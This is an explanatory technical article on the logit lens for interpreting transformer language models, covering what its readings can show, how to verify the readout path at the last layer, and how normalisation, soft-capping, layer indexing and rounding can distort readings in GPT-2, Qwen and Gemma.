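# Where the logit lens misleads: normalisation, architecture and small models

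## What the logit lens computes and what a reading can claim

The logit lens is a method for looking inside a language model partway through its computation. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and turn only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer's output and prints the resulting words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method on the forum LessWrong in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It has stayed popular, partly because it needs no training and only a few lines of code.

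The logit lens usually produces a grid with one column per input word, one row per layer, and a decoded word in every cell. We need to know what the lens computes before we can judge whether this grid is a transcript of the model's reasoning, as readers can easily assume.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector of 1,600 numbers per token. From then on, it works only with such vectors, one for each position in the text.

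Forty-eight layers then revise the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which lets each position use the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any position is the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one position after a given layer a hidden state.

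After the last layer, a final norm rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then turns it into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model does this at every position, so a prompt that mentions Dallas produces a prediction for the token after "Dallas", although people normally look only at the prediction after the final token.

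The simplest summary of a distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is the top-1 token, the most probable one. A token's rank is its place in the order of probability, so the top-1 token has rank 1. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures spread in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 15.6 if the probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. KL divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i / q_i)$, compares two distributions and is 0 only if they are identical.

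These summaries can lead to different conclusions about the same reading. For example, a model's final output might give three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the reading at an earlier layer gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Both distributions have an entropy of 1.16 bits, so a plot of entropy would show no change between the two layers. But the top-1 token differs, the final output's top token has rank 2 in the earlier reading, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.90 bits.

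### The lens as a model whose later layers add nothing

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state at one position after layer $\ell$, and let $F_\ell$ be everything that layer adds. (Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on earlier positions; the notation leaves that out.) In a pre-norm model, where each sublayer normalises its own input and nothing normalises the running sum until the end, one layer does this:

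$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Applying the rule over and over, from layer $\ell$ up to the last layer $L$, gives the model's true logits as a function of $h_\ell$ and all later updates:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

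Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derived the lens this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, and went on to build a trained version of it. At the last layer the sum is empty, so the reading must equal the model's real output, and a mismatch means there is a bug. Only the formula with the norm reproduces that output. Some accounts, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leave the norm out, while *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, applies each model's own final norm and output matrix.

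At any layer before the last, a reading describes a counterfactual. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the model's prediction at that layer on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. But the model was not trained to work under that assumption. The later layers add something at every position of every text, and Belrose and colleagues point out that replacing it with zero is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the later layers add, on average, a vector that favours common words. The network can come to rely on that average as a constant correction, but the lens discards it along with everything else those layers add. Every reading from that layer will then be off in the same direction, whatever the text. On some models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the plain lens fails to produce plausible predictions at all. Deleting the later terms also changes the factor by which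 the norm multiplies $h_\ell$, because the norm rescales the whole sum.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, its successor, and printed the top-1 token at every other layer (using an unusual form of the normalisation). The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and after those better guesses, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. Not every position showed every phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175" the early guess was "million" and the final one a comma, where the real text had "billion". So the readings converge on the model's answer, which may be wrong.

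GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so a reading of the raw embedding gives back roughly the input token. After a single layer, however, the reading was already closer to the final output than to the input. This surprised him more, since one might expect the readings to change gradually from input to output across the layers. The post's first conclusion was that the model discards its input at once.

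Two commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance, since it is not symmetric, and suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. nostalgebraist did so and added the result to the post. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the input token is mostly gone from the top of the list.

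A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had applied essentially the same method to BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. They found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from every hidden layer. The contrast with GPT-2 is understandable because BERT's output at each position concerns the token at that position, while GPT-2's concerns the next one.

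Training applies the unembedding matrix only to the last hidden state, but nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect the logit lens to work on earlier ones. First, each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so leaving the vector unchanged is the easy default, and a direction that means "Paris" at layer 20 tends to mean it at layer 21 unless changing it improves the model's predictions. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the weights. One change of size 4 would add 16 to such a penalty, while four changes of size 1 would add only 4 in total, so training favours spreading a computation over many small steps.

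Neither reason is a guarantee, and the same post gives a counterexample. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and later layers work in the rotated coordinates. It would lose no information and produce the same final output, but the lens would give garbage in the middle layers because it multiplies a rotated vector by an unrotated matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes the more general point that the residual stream has no built-in coordinates, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. Nonsense at layer 5 therefore doesn't show that layer 5 has computed nothing useful.

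Real models seem closer to the friendly case than to the rotating one. Belrose and colleagues replaced each layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, in turn with a step that does nothing. Only the first layer was crucial, and losing any other barely hurt the model's predictions. They also found that, at least 95% of the time, a layer's update points in a direction that lowers the model's error, though only weakly. Both results fit gradual refinement, in which neighbouring layers share most of their coordinates. But they are weaker support for the lens than they may appear. Deleting one layer sets only one term of the sum to zero and lets the layers above compensate, whereas the lens sets every later term to zero at once. Small shifts between neighbours can also add up over thirty layers.

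### Decodable, predicted, used

If a cell in the grid shows "Texas", a reader might draw three conclusions, each stronger than the last. The first is that the token is decodable here, meaning that applying the norm and the unembedding matrix to this hidden state gives "Texas" a high score. The second is that the model currently predicts "Texas" as the most likely next token. The third is that the model uses this information, meaning that what happens in later layers or at later positions depends on it.

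The logit lens measures what can be decoded from an intermediate layer. Its top-1 token is a prediction only in the narrow sense that, by definition, the model would output it if all later layers added nothing. To be a prediction in the ordinary sense, the token must be present as a candidate for the next position, but it could instead be an ingredient of some other computation or a by-product. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, and the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The reading alone can't show whether "steward" was a candidate answer that later layers replaced or a loose association with pilots that was never a candidate.

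*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows most clearly that the claims are separate. It tests Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and 24 similar questions about other American cities. The model correctly answers "Austin" to the first and also gets the others right. The paper reads the hidden states with the logit lens and with the Jacobian lens, which first maps a hidden state to the final layer using the average effect that a small change in that state has on the final hidden state.

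At the city token, the state is among the logit lens's top five words from a median of layer 22, and among the Jacobian lens's from layer 7. A wrong state, borrowed from another question as a control, never entered the top five of either lens. So "Texas" can be decoded at "Dallas", even though the model predicts a comma as the next token.

"Texas" is also decodable at the final token, "is", from around layer 23 with the Jacobian lens and layer 25 with the logit lens, and "Austin" appears after it. To test whether this order reflects a two-step inference, in which the model moves the state to the last position and converts it into a capital there, Zahedi and colleagues edited hidden states. They removed the part of the vector along the "Texas" direction, added a corresponding amount of "California", and let the remaining layers run. Such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40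 pairs when made at the city token at layer 21, but in at most 8% when made at the last token. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

So the same word is readable in two places, but the model computes the capital from only one of them. Editing the copy at the last token changed the output, but the answer "Austin" doesn't come from that copy. The failed swaps call for some caution, because a swap changes only one direction in the vector and the layers above could read the state along another. The experiment also covers only one model and one prompt format. Still, the edits are evidence against the two-step story, which a reader of the grid would have told with confidence.

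The Dallas data also show that the logit lens can miss information that affects the answer. The swap at layer 21 succeeded one layer before the median layer at which the lens first shows the state, so someone using only the lens would have found nothing about Texas there. A word's absence from a reading is therefore no better evidence that the model lacks the information than its presence is evidence that the model uses it.

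Letter counting is a second case, in which the model holds the right answer but outputs a wrong one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, and could still recover it when the model's own answer was wrong. Whether information can be decoded depends on the decoder, and a classifier trained for the task can recover information that the unembedding matrix does not.

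Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to ask where the correct answer gets lost. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the right one, saw it widen in the last layers, and concluded that those layers suppress the right answer. The lens alone can't establish this, because the gap also widens if probability spread over many answers concentrates on a wrong one and the right answer never had much probability. Their activation patching, in which they copied hidden activations from one run of the model into another, gives some independent support. In those experiments, one attention component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed the model away from the correct count, though they describe this evidence as less precise than the lens.

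A claim that an answer is decodable can be quite strong if it comes with a comparison and does not extend to whether the model uses the answer. Zahedi and colleagues also asked Gemma to reason step by step, and checked whether its final answer was readable in the question before it had written any reasoning. For questions that need a single fact, the logit lens ranked the answer first at some point in the question in 89% of cases, and a plausible wrong answer in at most 5%. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure for the final answer was 7%, below the 16–20% for the wrong answer across the two lenses, so the reading gives no evidence that the final answer was already present. They ran no edits in this experiment, and they claim only that the answer is present before the reasoning, leaving open whether the model uses it.

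## Reproducing the model's own path from hidden state to logits

The last layer is the place to start, because it is the only layer with a known right answer: the lens must reproduce the model's own output. The test requires a list of every operation the model applies between its last hidden state and its logits, called the readout path. Applying those operations to the last hidden state and subtracting the model's logits should give zero for every logit in exact arithmetic.

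The comparison should cover all the logits, not just the top-1 token, because several common mistakes change the probabilities without changing the top token. It should also use the logits the model itself returned. If the same faulty code produces both sets of logits, both will contain the same error and the test will still pass.

*JLence*, a small open-source reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, runs this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. The largest difference between a lens logit and the corresponding model logit was 0.0. The code matches the model's logits by calling the model's own norm and output matrix instead of rewriting them, and by running everything in 32-bit precision. For Gemma 2, it also has to add a step explicitly because that model alters its logits after the output matrix.

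Comparing two lenses with each other is a similar-looking but weaker check. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, replaces the Jacobian lens's map with the identity, which should turn it into the logit lens, and reports a difference of exactly zero between the two. This shows that the lenses share a final step, but not that the step matches GPT-2's, because anything missing from it would be missing from both lenses.

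The paths of three well-known model families show how much can differ:

| Model | Final norm | Output matrix | After the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm with gain and bias | shared with the input embeddings | nothing |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm, gain stored directly | separate | nothing |
| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm, gain stored as its difference from 1 | shared with the input embeddings | soft cap at 30 |

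### Which vector the code captures

The residual stream can be read in at least three places in a layer: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. Datta and colleagues read the first two at each layer of their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, as well as the state after the final layer. The state before attention in one layer is the same vector as the state after the MLP in the previous layer, so two papers can report the same reading under different layer numbers.

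Layer numbering also causes confusion. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for the most widely used model library, describes a list called `hidden_states` that holds the output of the embeddings followed by one state per layer. A model with 28 layers therefore returns 29 entries. Someone who numbers the layers from 0 to 27 and reads `hidden_states[27]` for the last layer gets the state after the second-to-last layer instead.

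An off-by-one-layer error is hard to see in the results. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of Jacobian lenses for an open model, describes an attempt that captured each layer's input, where the reference code captures its output. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published one, where 1 means the same direction, and the corrected code reached 0.9984. Two lenses fitted to different samples of text at one checkpoint agreed at 0.987, so 0.96 is worse than sampling noise would explain, but recognising this requires measuring the noise first. The page reports that this and three other wrong attempts all gave plausible numbers.

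A hook (a small function that records a module's input or output) can also capture something other than the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, the attention module's input is a normalised copy of the stream, already scaled by that layer's own gain. Datta and colleagues avoid normalising such a vector twice by applying a norm only where the captured vector is not already the output of one. But they refer to the "corresponding" normalisation layer, which could mean either the sublayer's norm or the final one. The two have different gains, and only the final norm is part of the readout path.

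### Norms, projections and biases

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most models store $g_i$ itself. Gemma stores $w_i = g_i - 1$, so vLLM, a program for running language models, multiplies by $1 + w_i$. A hand-written norm that multiplies by $w_i$ instead turns a gain of 1.2 into 0.2 and a gain of 0.9 into −0.1. The negative gain reverses the sign of that coordinate's contribution to each logit. Nothing later in the path corrects these errors, because the gain is applied after the division.

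Some models also put a projection between the hidden state and the output matrix, because their token vectors are shorter than their hidden states. OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, appears to be one, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers and token vectors of 512, which readers can check in its configuration file. Leaving out this projection normally causes an error because the shapes don't fit, but most other omissions don't cause one.

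A missing bias is one of these. Some models add a bias to the logits directly, and a LayerNorm can have the same effect without one. If $\hat{h}$ is the hidden state after centring and rescaling, $g$ the gain and $b$ the learned bias of the norm, then

$$(g \odot \hat{h} + b)\,W_U = (g \odot \hat{h})\,W_U + b\,W_U$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The last term doesn't depend on the text at all. It adds the same fixed amount to a given token's logit at every position and every layer.

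In GPT-2 small, the shared bias is large enough to change what an early reading seems to show. The failed-replication post measured a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of token frequency, over a sample of 300,000 tokens. (GPT-2 has no separate output bias, so the term presumably comes from the final LayerNorm.) When the logit lens was applied at layer 0, the model's eventual top token had a median rank of 43 with the bias and 910 without it. Much of the apparent early success thus came from a constant that favours common tokens, so a good rank in an early layer may owe little to the hidden state. The lens still needs the bias to follow the model's path, and it fails at the last layer without it.

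One way to avoid these mistakes is to implement the path from hidden state to logits once and use it for every layer. In the tuned lens library, *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* does this with a single module that takes a hidden state and returns logits.

### Gemma's embeddings at layer 0

Gemma multiplies every token's embedding by $\sqrt{d}$ before the first layer, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. In Gemma-2-2b, $d$ is 2,304, so the factor is 48. The same embedding matrix also produces the logits, but without this scaling.

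"Layer 0" can therefore mean either of two vectors, one 48 times as long as the other. In a common implementation, the multiplication comes after the embedding lookup, so a hook on the lookup captures the short vector, but the first layer receives the long one. If the lens applies the final norm, the choice hardly matters, because the norm cancels any overall factor, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$. Without the norm, the choice changes every logit by a factor of 48. The choice also matters when rebuilding the residual stream by adding up its parts, for example to measure how much the embedding and each layer contribute to a token's score. Starting from the short vector gives the embedding about 2% of its true weight in that sum.

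The last-layer test can't detect an error in the embedding the lens uses at layer 0, because the test starts from the state after the last layer, which the model computed with the correct embedding.

### Soft-capping

Gemma 2 limits the size of its logits. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the default cap as 30, and the model replaces each raw logit $z$ with

$$30\,\tanh(z/30)$$

The function is close to $z$ for small logits and levels off towards 30 for large ones. If two tokens have raw logits of 20 and 10, the cap changes them to 17.5 and 9.65. The order of tokens never changes, because a larger $z$ always gives a larger result. But the gap between these two shrinks from 10 to about 7.8, and softmax turns gaps between logits into ratios of probability. The cap therefore reduces the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's from about 22,000 to about 2,500.

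A lens that leaves out the cap therefore ranks the tokens correctly but gives them the wrong probabilities. Its entropy will be too low, and its KL divergence from the model's output will not reach zero at the last layer. A single scaling factor can't correct this afterwards, because the cap compresses large logits more than small ones. For example, it reduces the gap between raw logits of 30 and 40 from 10 to about 3.3.

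The omission is easy to make. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, gives a short recipe that hooks the output of each Llama layer, then applies the final norm and the output matrix. This is correct for Llama. Applied to Gemma 2, the recipe would still run, print sensible words and pass a check on top tokens, despite the omission.

Gemma 2 also caps attention scores at 50. This cap lies outside the readout path, so the lens shouldn't apply it, but the hidden states depend on it. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, lacked both caps until a June 2024 patch by abetlen (2024), *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2*. If someone had taken hidden states and logits from the earlier version and left the final logit cap out of the lens, the lens output would have matched the reference logits perfectly at the last layer, although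 both would have been wrong for Gemma 2 as Google trained it. The reference logits therefore have to come from a correct implementation.

### Normalising twice

The last hidden state a library returns may already have gone through the final norm, so a loop that applies the norm to every returned state may normalise that one twice. Hugging Face warns that the last entry of `hidden_states` may differ from `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. It doesn't list those models or say which of the two outputs is raw. This can be checked by multiplying the last entry by the output matrix without any norm, then applying whatever the model does after that matrix. If the result matches the model's logits, the entry was already normalised.

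Applying RMSNorm twice does more than repeat a harmless rescaling. Let $u$ be the vector after division by its root mean square. The first pass gives $g \odot u$. The second divides that by its own root mean square and multiplies by the gain again:

$$\frac{g \odot g \odot u}{\text{rms}(g \odot u)}$$

So the gain is effectively squared, apart from an overall factor. If every coordinate had the same gain, the second pass would change nothing, but trained gains differ. Take a vector with two coordinates, $u = (1, 1)$, and gains of 2 and 0.5. One pass gives (2, 0.5) and a second gives about (2.74, 0.17), so the ratio between the coordinates grows from 4 to 16. Suppose token A's logit depends only on the first coordinate, with weight 1, and token B's only on the second, with weight 5. Token B has the higher logit after one pass, 2.5 to 2, but token A has the higher logit after two, 2.74 to 0.86.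 With LayerNorm, the bias and the second mean subtraction complicate the formula, and the gain is only roughly squared.

The error usually affects only the last layer, because the earlier entries are raw. On a plot, it appears as a sudden change at the last layer, which a reader could mistake for something that layer does.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made this mistake and then corrected it. The paper studies why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt has just forbidden. In the first version, the lens normalised twice at the last of the model's 28 layers, and one of the main results came from that layer. Based on lens readings before and after the layer's MLP, the first version reported that the MLP added 0.39 to the forbidden word's probability when the model broke the rule and 0.10 when it obeyed, a ratio of nearly four. The current version measures the MLP's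 contribution in logits and finds 12.4 against 9.7, for prompts where the word was at least 80% likely without the rule. The difference remains but is proportionally much smaller. It is impossible to say how much of the change comes from the second norm, because the units also changed and the rerun fixed several other errors, including a missing chat template. The corrected code checks with every experiment that the lens at the last layer matches the model's output.

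A failed test doesn't identify the cause. In a forum thread about hidden states whose title ends in "*always returns the same logit regardless of the question*", a user normalises each returned state by hand, multiplies by the gain and the output matrix, and finds that the last state doesn't reproduce the model's answer. Double normalisation is one possible cause. But the code also computes a single mean and standard deviation over the whole array, which mixes token positions, and it subtracts the mean, which is wrong if the model uses RMSNorm. It then keeps only the token decoded from the first position. When the array holds a whole prompt, that position can't depend on a question that comes after it, which alone would probably explain why the output never changes. Replacing the handwritten steps one at a time with the model's own modules would show which faults matter.

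### Rounding

Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a logit near 20 by up to 0.0625. A difference of 0.05 between the lens's last-layer logits and the model's own could therefore come from rounding or from a real mistake.

According to vLLM's notes, Gemma's norm differs from the ordinary RMSNorm in when it rounds, as well as in its $1 + w$ convention. It multiplies by the gain before converting back to the lower precision, whereas the ordinary RMSNorm converts first. The two orders give slightly different numbers from the same weights. Rounding also affects Gemma's embedding factor, which half precision changes from 55.43 to 55.5 in a model with 3,072 coordinates.

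Rana measured how large such effects are over a full run. When the same prompt was processed in bfloat16 in different batches, its next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003. The difference was at least 0.04 for one prompt in ten, and the largest among 250 prompts was 0.18. A lens reading from one batch and reference logits from another could therefore disagree visibly even without a bug. The lens reading and the reference logits should come from the same forward pass, and the test should run in 32-bit precision, as it does in *JLence*. Any difference that remains is much more likely to come from a mistake in the path.

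### What a pass leaves unchecked

The test covers the readout path and the state after the last layer. It doesn't show whether the code labelled the earlier states correctly, particularly if the last state came from a different hook or part of the library. A separate check for the earlier states is to feed, for example, the state recorded as layer 12's output into layer 13 at the same position, then run the rest of the model with nothing else changed. The logits must stay the same. Before activation patching, Rana runs a related check and confirms that patching nothing leaves the probability exactly the same.

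Even when every label is right, the logit lens may read earlier layers poorly. *JLence* gave its four models a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and tracked the rank of "Paris" through the layers. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, had passed the last-layer test with a difference of zero. In the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens still ranked "Paris" between about 50,000 and 120,000, and its readings stayed noisy until around layer 22 of 28. The Jacobian lens, using the same norm and output matrix, ranked it between 11 and 61 by layers 8 to 10. In the middle of Gemma-2-9b, the logit lens ranked "Paris" between about 4,000 and 150,000, and it didn't read the word clearly until layer 31 of 42.

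This is one prompt, but a broader measurement in the same project gave a similar result. Between layers 19 and 26 of Gemma-2-9b, the logit lens's top-1 token matched the model's final choice only 6% to 8% of the time, and at the last layer it matched every time. A correct readout path rules out one explanation for such readings, that the code computes something other than the model's own final step. But that step may still be unsuited to a vector from layer 10, which it was never trained to decode.

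## Choosing how to normalise an intermediate hidden state

The last-layer test shows which norm belongs in the readout path only for the last hidden state. The model never applies its final norm to an intermediate state, such as the one after layer 10, so there is no output to check that reading against. Researchers normalise intermediate states in different ways, and some of these choices change the top token. To judge a reading, it helps to look at how each part of the norm affects the logits.

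### What each part of the norm does

LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the hidden state's coordinates, divides by a scale $\sigma$ (their standard deviation, with the tiny constant $\epsilon$ added under the root), multiplies by the gain $g$ and adds the bias $b$. If $w_t$ is the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, that token's logit is

$$z_t = \frac{\big(g \odot (h - \mu)\big) \cdot w_t}{\sigma(h)} + b \cdot w_t$$

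RMSNorm omits the mean and the bias from this formula and uses the root mean square as the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the norm of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

At any one position, the scale is the same for every token, so it works like a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax. A larger scale flattens the distribution and raises its entropy, while a smaller one sharpens it. Changing the scale can reorder the tokens only if there is a bias, because the scale doesn't divide the bias. Suppose two tokens have scores of 6 and 2 before division, and the bias adds 1.5 to the second. With a scale of 2, the logits are 3 and 2.5, so the first token leads. With a scale of 4, they are 1.5 and 2, so the second token leads.

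The gain multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed number, which changes the direction of the vector and can put any token on top. Because these numbers are fixed, they can be multiplied into the unembedding matrix once and then forgotten. The same is true of the mean subtraction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fold both into one effective vector $u_t$ per token, which is $g \odot w_t$ with its own mean subtracted. The logit is then

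$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h}{\sigma(h)} + b \cdot w_t$$

The division by $\sigma(h)$ is the only remaining nonlinear step. The bias term is the constant from the previous section, which favours common tokens in GPT-2 small.

### One hidden state, four readings

For example, a model with RMSNorm might have a hidden state $h = (3, 4)$ and a final gain of $(2, 0.5)$. Token A's logit is the first coordinate of the vector that reaches the output matrix, and token B's is the second. The root mean square of $h$ is $\sqrt{12.5}$, or about 3.54. Dividing $h$ by this gives (0.85, 1.13), and multiplying each coordinate by its gain then gives (1.70, 0.57).

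The table also includes a norm from elsewhere in the model, with an invented gain of $(1, 1.5)$, and shows what happens when the hidden state is ten times as long.

| Treatment of $h$ | Logits of A and B | Top token for $h$ | Top token for $10h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 3 and 4 | B, 0.73 | B, 0.99995 |
| Norm without gain | 0.85 and 1.13 | B, 0.57 | B, 0.57 |
| Norm with another layer's gain | 0.85 and 1.70 | B, 0.70 | B, 0.70 |
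| Full final norm | 1.70 and 0.57 | A, 0.76 | A, 0.76 |

If this were the last hidden state, the model would output A, and only the full final norm would show that.

Reading the hidden state without a norm and with the full norm gives different answers but similar entropies, 0.84 and 0.80 bits respectively, so a plot of entropy would hardly show the disagreement.

The length of $h$ affects the reading only when the norm is left out. Making $h$ ten times as long without changing its direction then cuts the entropy of that reading from 0.84 bits to less than 0.001. In pre-norm models the hidden state usually gets longer with depth, because every layer adds to the running sum. This alone tends to make an entropy curve computed without the norm fall from layer to layer, and the fall is easy to mistake for the model settling on a prediction.

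### The recipes in print

The most common method applies the final norm once, as Rana does, so the last-layer figures are the model's actual output probabilities. On prompts where the forbidden word was at least 80% likely without the instruction to avoid it, its average probability with the instruction was 0.86 when the model went on to use the word and 0.22 when it didn't.

**No norm.** In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) write the lens as $z = W_U h$ followed by softmax, without normalising the hidden state $h$. They train a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict from these readings whether a model has answered a question correctly. The inputs include the entropy at each layer, the rank of the output token and its negative log-probability (the cross-entropy). On TriviaQA, the classifier was right 73% to 78% of the time across six Llama,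 Gemma and Qwen models, all of which use RMSNorm.

Those accuracies hold whichever recipe was used, because a classifier can use any number that correlates with being right. The interpretation is less secure. The most important inputs were the entropy and cross-entropy at the last layer, and Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the output distribution directly captures the model's confidence. But their formula, taken literally, doesn't give the output distribution at the last layer. It would if the code took its hidden states from a library that returns the last one already normalised. Then the last layer's state would be correctly normalised and the others not normalised at all, which could itself help make the last layer look special.

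They also trained classifiers directly on hidden states and found virtually the same performance whether or not they first standardised each coordinate using fixed means and variances. They take this to mean that the classifier is insensitive to absolute magnitudes. But each decision tree in a random forest splits on a threshold in one coordinate at a time, and the threshold moves along with the data, so standardising should make little difference. A norm divides each example by that example's own scale, which can change how the examples are ordered along a coordinate, so this check doesn't show whether applying a norm would matter.

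If a paper's text doesn't mention the norm, that is only weak evidence that its code omits it. Murphy and Brostow describe the logit lens as applying $W_U$ directly, even though their own method carefully accounts for the norm. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, also mentions only the unembedding matrix and softmax. It limits its analysis to the last ten layers, where romanised word fragments are visible in examples, and warns that readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. If its code does omit the norm, that omission would cause some of the poor calibration.

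Datta and colleagues may be using **the layer's own norm**, since their term "corresponding" norm is ambiguous. With this recipe, the gain changes from one layer to the next, so two layers with the same hidden state could give different top tokens, as in the last two rows of the table.

Datta and colleagues ran their experiments in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, which may make the ambiguity in "corresponding" harmless. The library's standard loading function folds each norm's gain into the matrix that follows it. After folding, every norm in the model only rescales, and the final norm's gain is part of $W_U$. Applying a sublayer's norm and then $W_U$ therefore gives the same result as applying the final norm and then $W_U$, apart from any difference in $\epsilon$. If they kept the default setting, their readings would be the same whichever norm they meant. With unfolded weights,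 using the sublayer's norm would be an error.

**Norm without gain.** *interpreting GPT* explains in a note for experts that its vectors are layer outputs after layer norm "but before the learned point-wise transformation", which leaves out both the gain and the bias. Every layer gets the same treatment, so the layers can be compared, but the readings lack the constant boost that the bias gives common tokens. This may explain some of the "weird nonsense like 'Garland'" that the post mentions in very early layers, since rare words can reach the top more easily without that boost. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the bias was measured in a smaller GPT-2 than the one in the post. A 2021 edit adds that a variant of the decoder made some models far easier to interpret, so the choice mattered beyond GPT-2.

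### Vectors close to zero

LayerNorm removes the effect of a vector's length unless the vector is very short, because it divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$ rather than by the standard deviation. Typically $\epsilon$ is about 0.00001 and its square root about 0.003. If a vector's standard deviation is a hundredth of that square root, the norm scales it up to a standard deviation of about 0.01 instead of 1. The vector's contribution to the logits is then about a hundredth of the usual size, while the bias's contribution is unchanged. All such vectors therefore give nearly the same reading as the zero vector.

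Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, encountered this when applying the lens to gradients. When a model trains on an example, an error signal passes backwards through the layers. At each layer and position, this signal is a vector of the same size as a hidden state. They trained GPT-2 medium to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona", and decoded these vectors. Because a training step subtracts the vectors from the weights, the word that training promotes appears at the bottom of the ranking. "Paris" appeared there for most of the vectors, but some gave fragments such as "VIDIA" instead. Katz and colleagues traced these fragments to vectors with almost no length.

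They don't explain why it is that fragment, but the formula suggests a reason. When a vector is near zero, the bias term alone determines the ranking, and if that term favours common tokens, rare fragments will come last. RMSNorm has no bias term, so the logits all shrink towards zero and the probabilities become nearly equal, but the tokens keep their order, at least in exact arithmetic.

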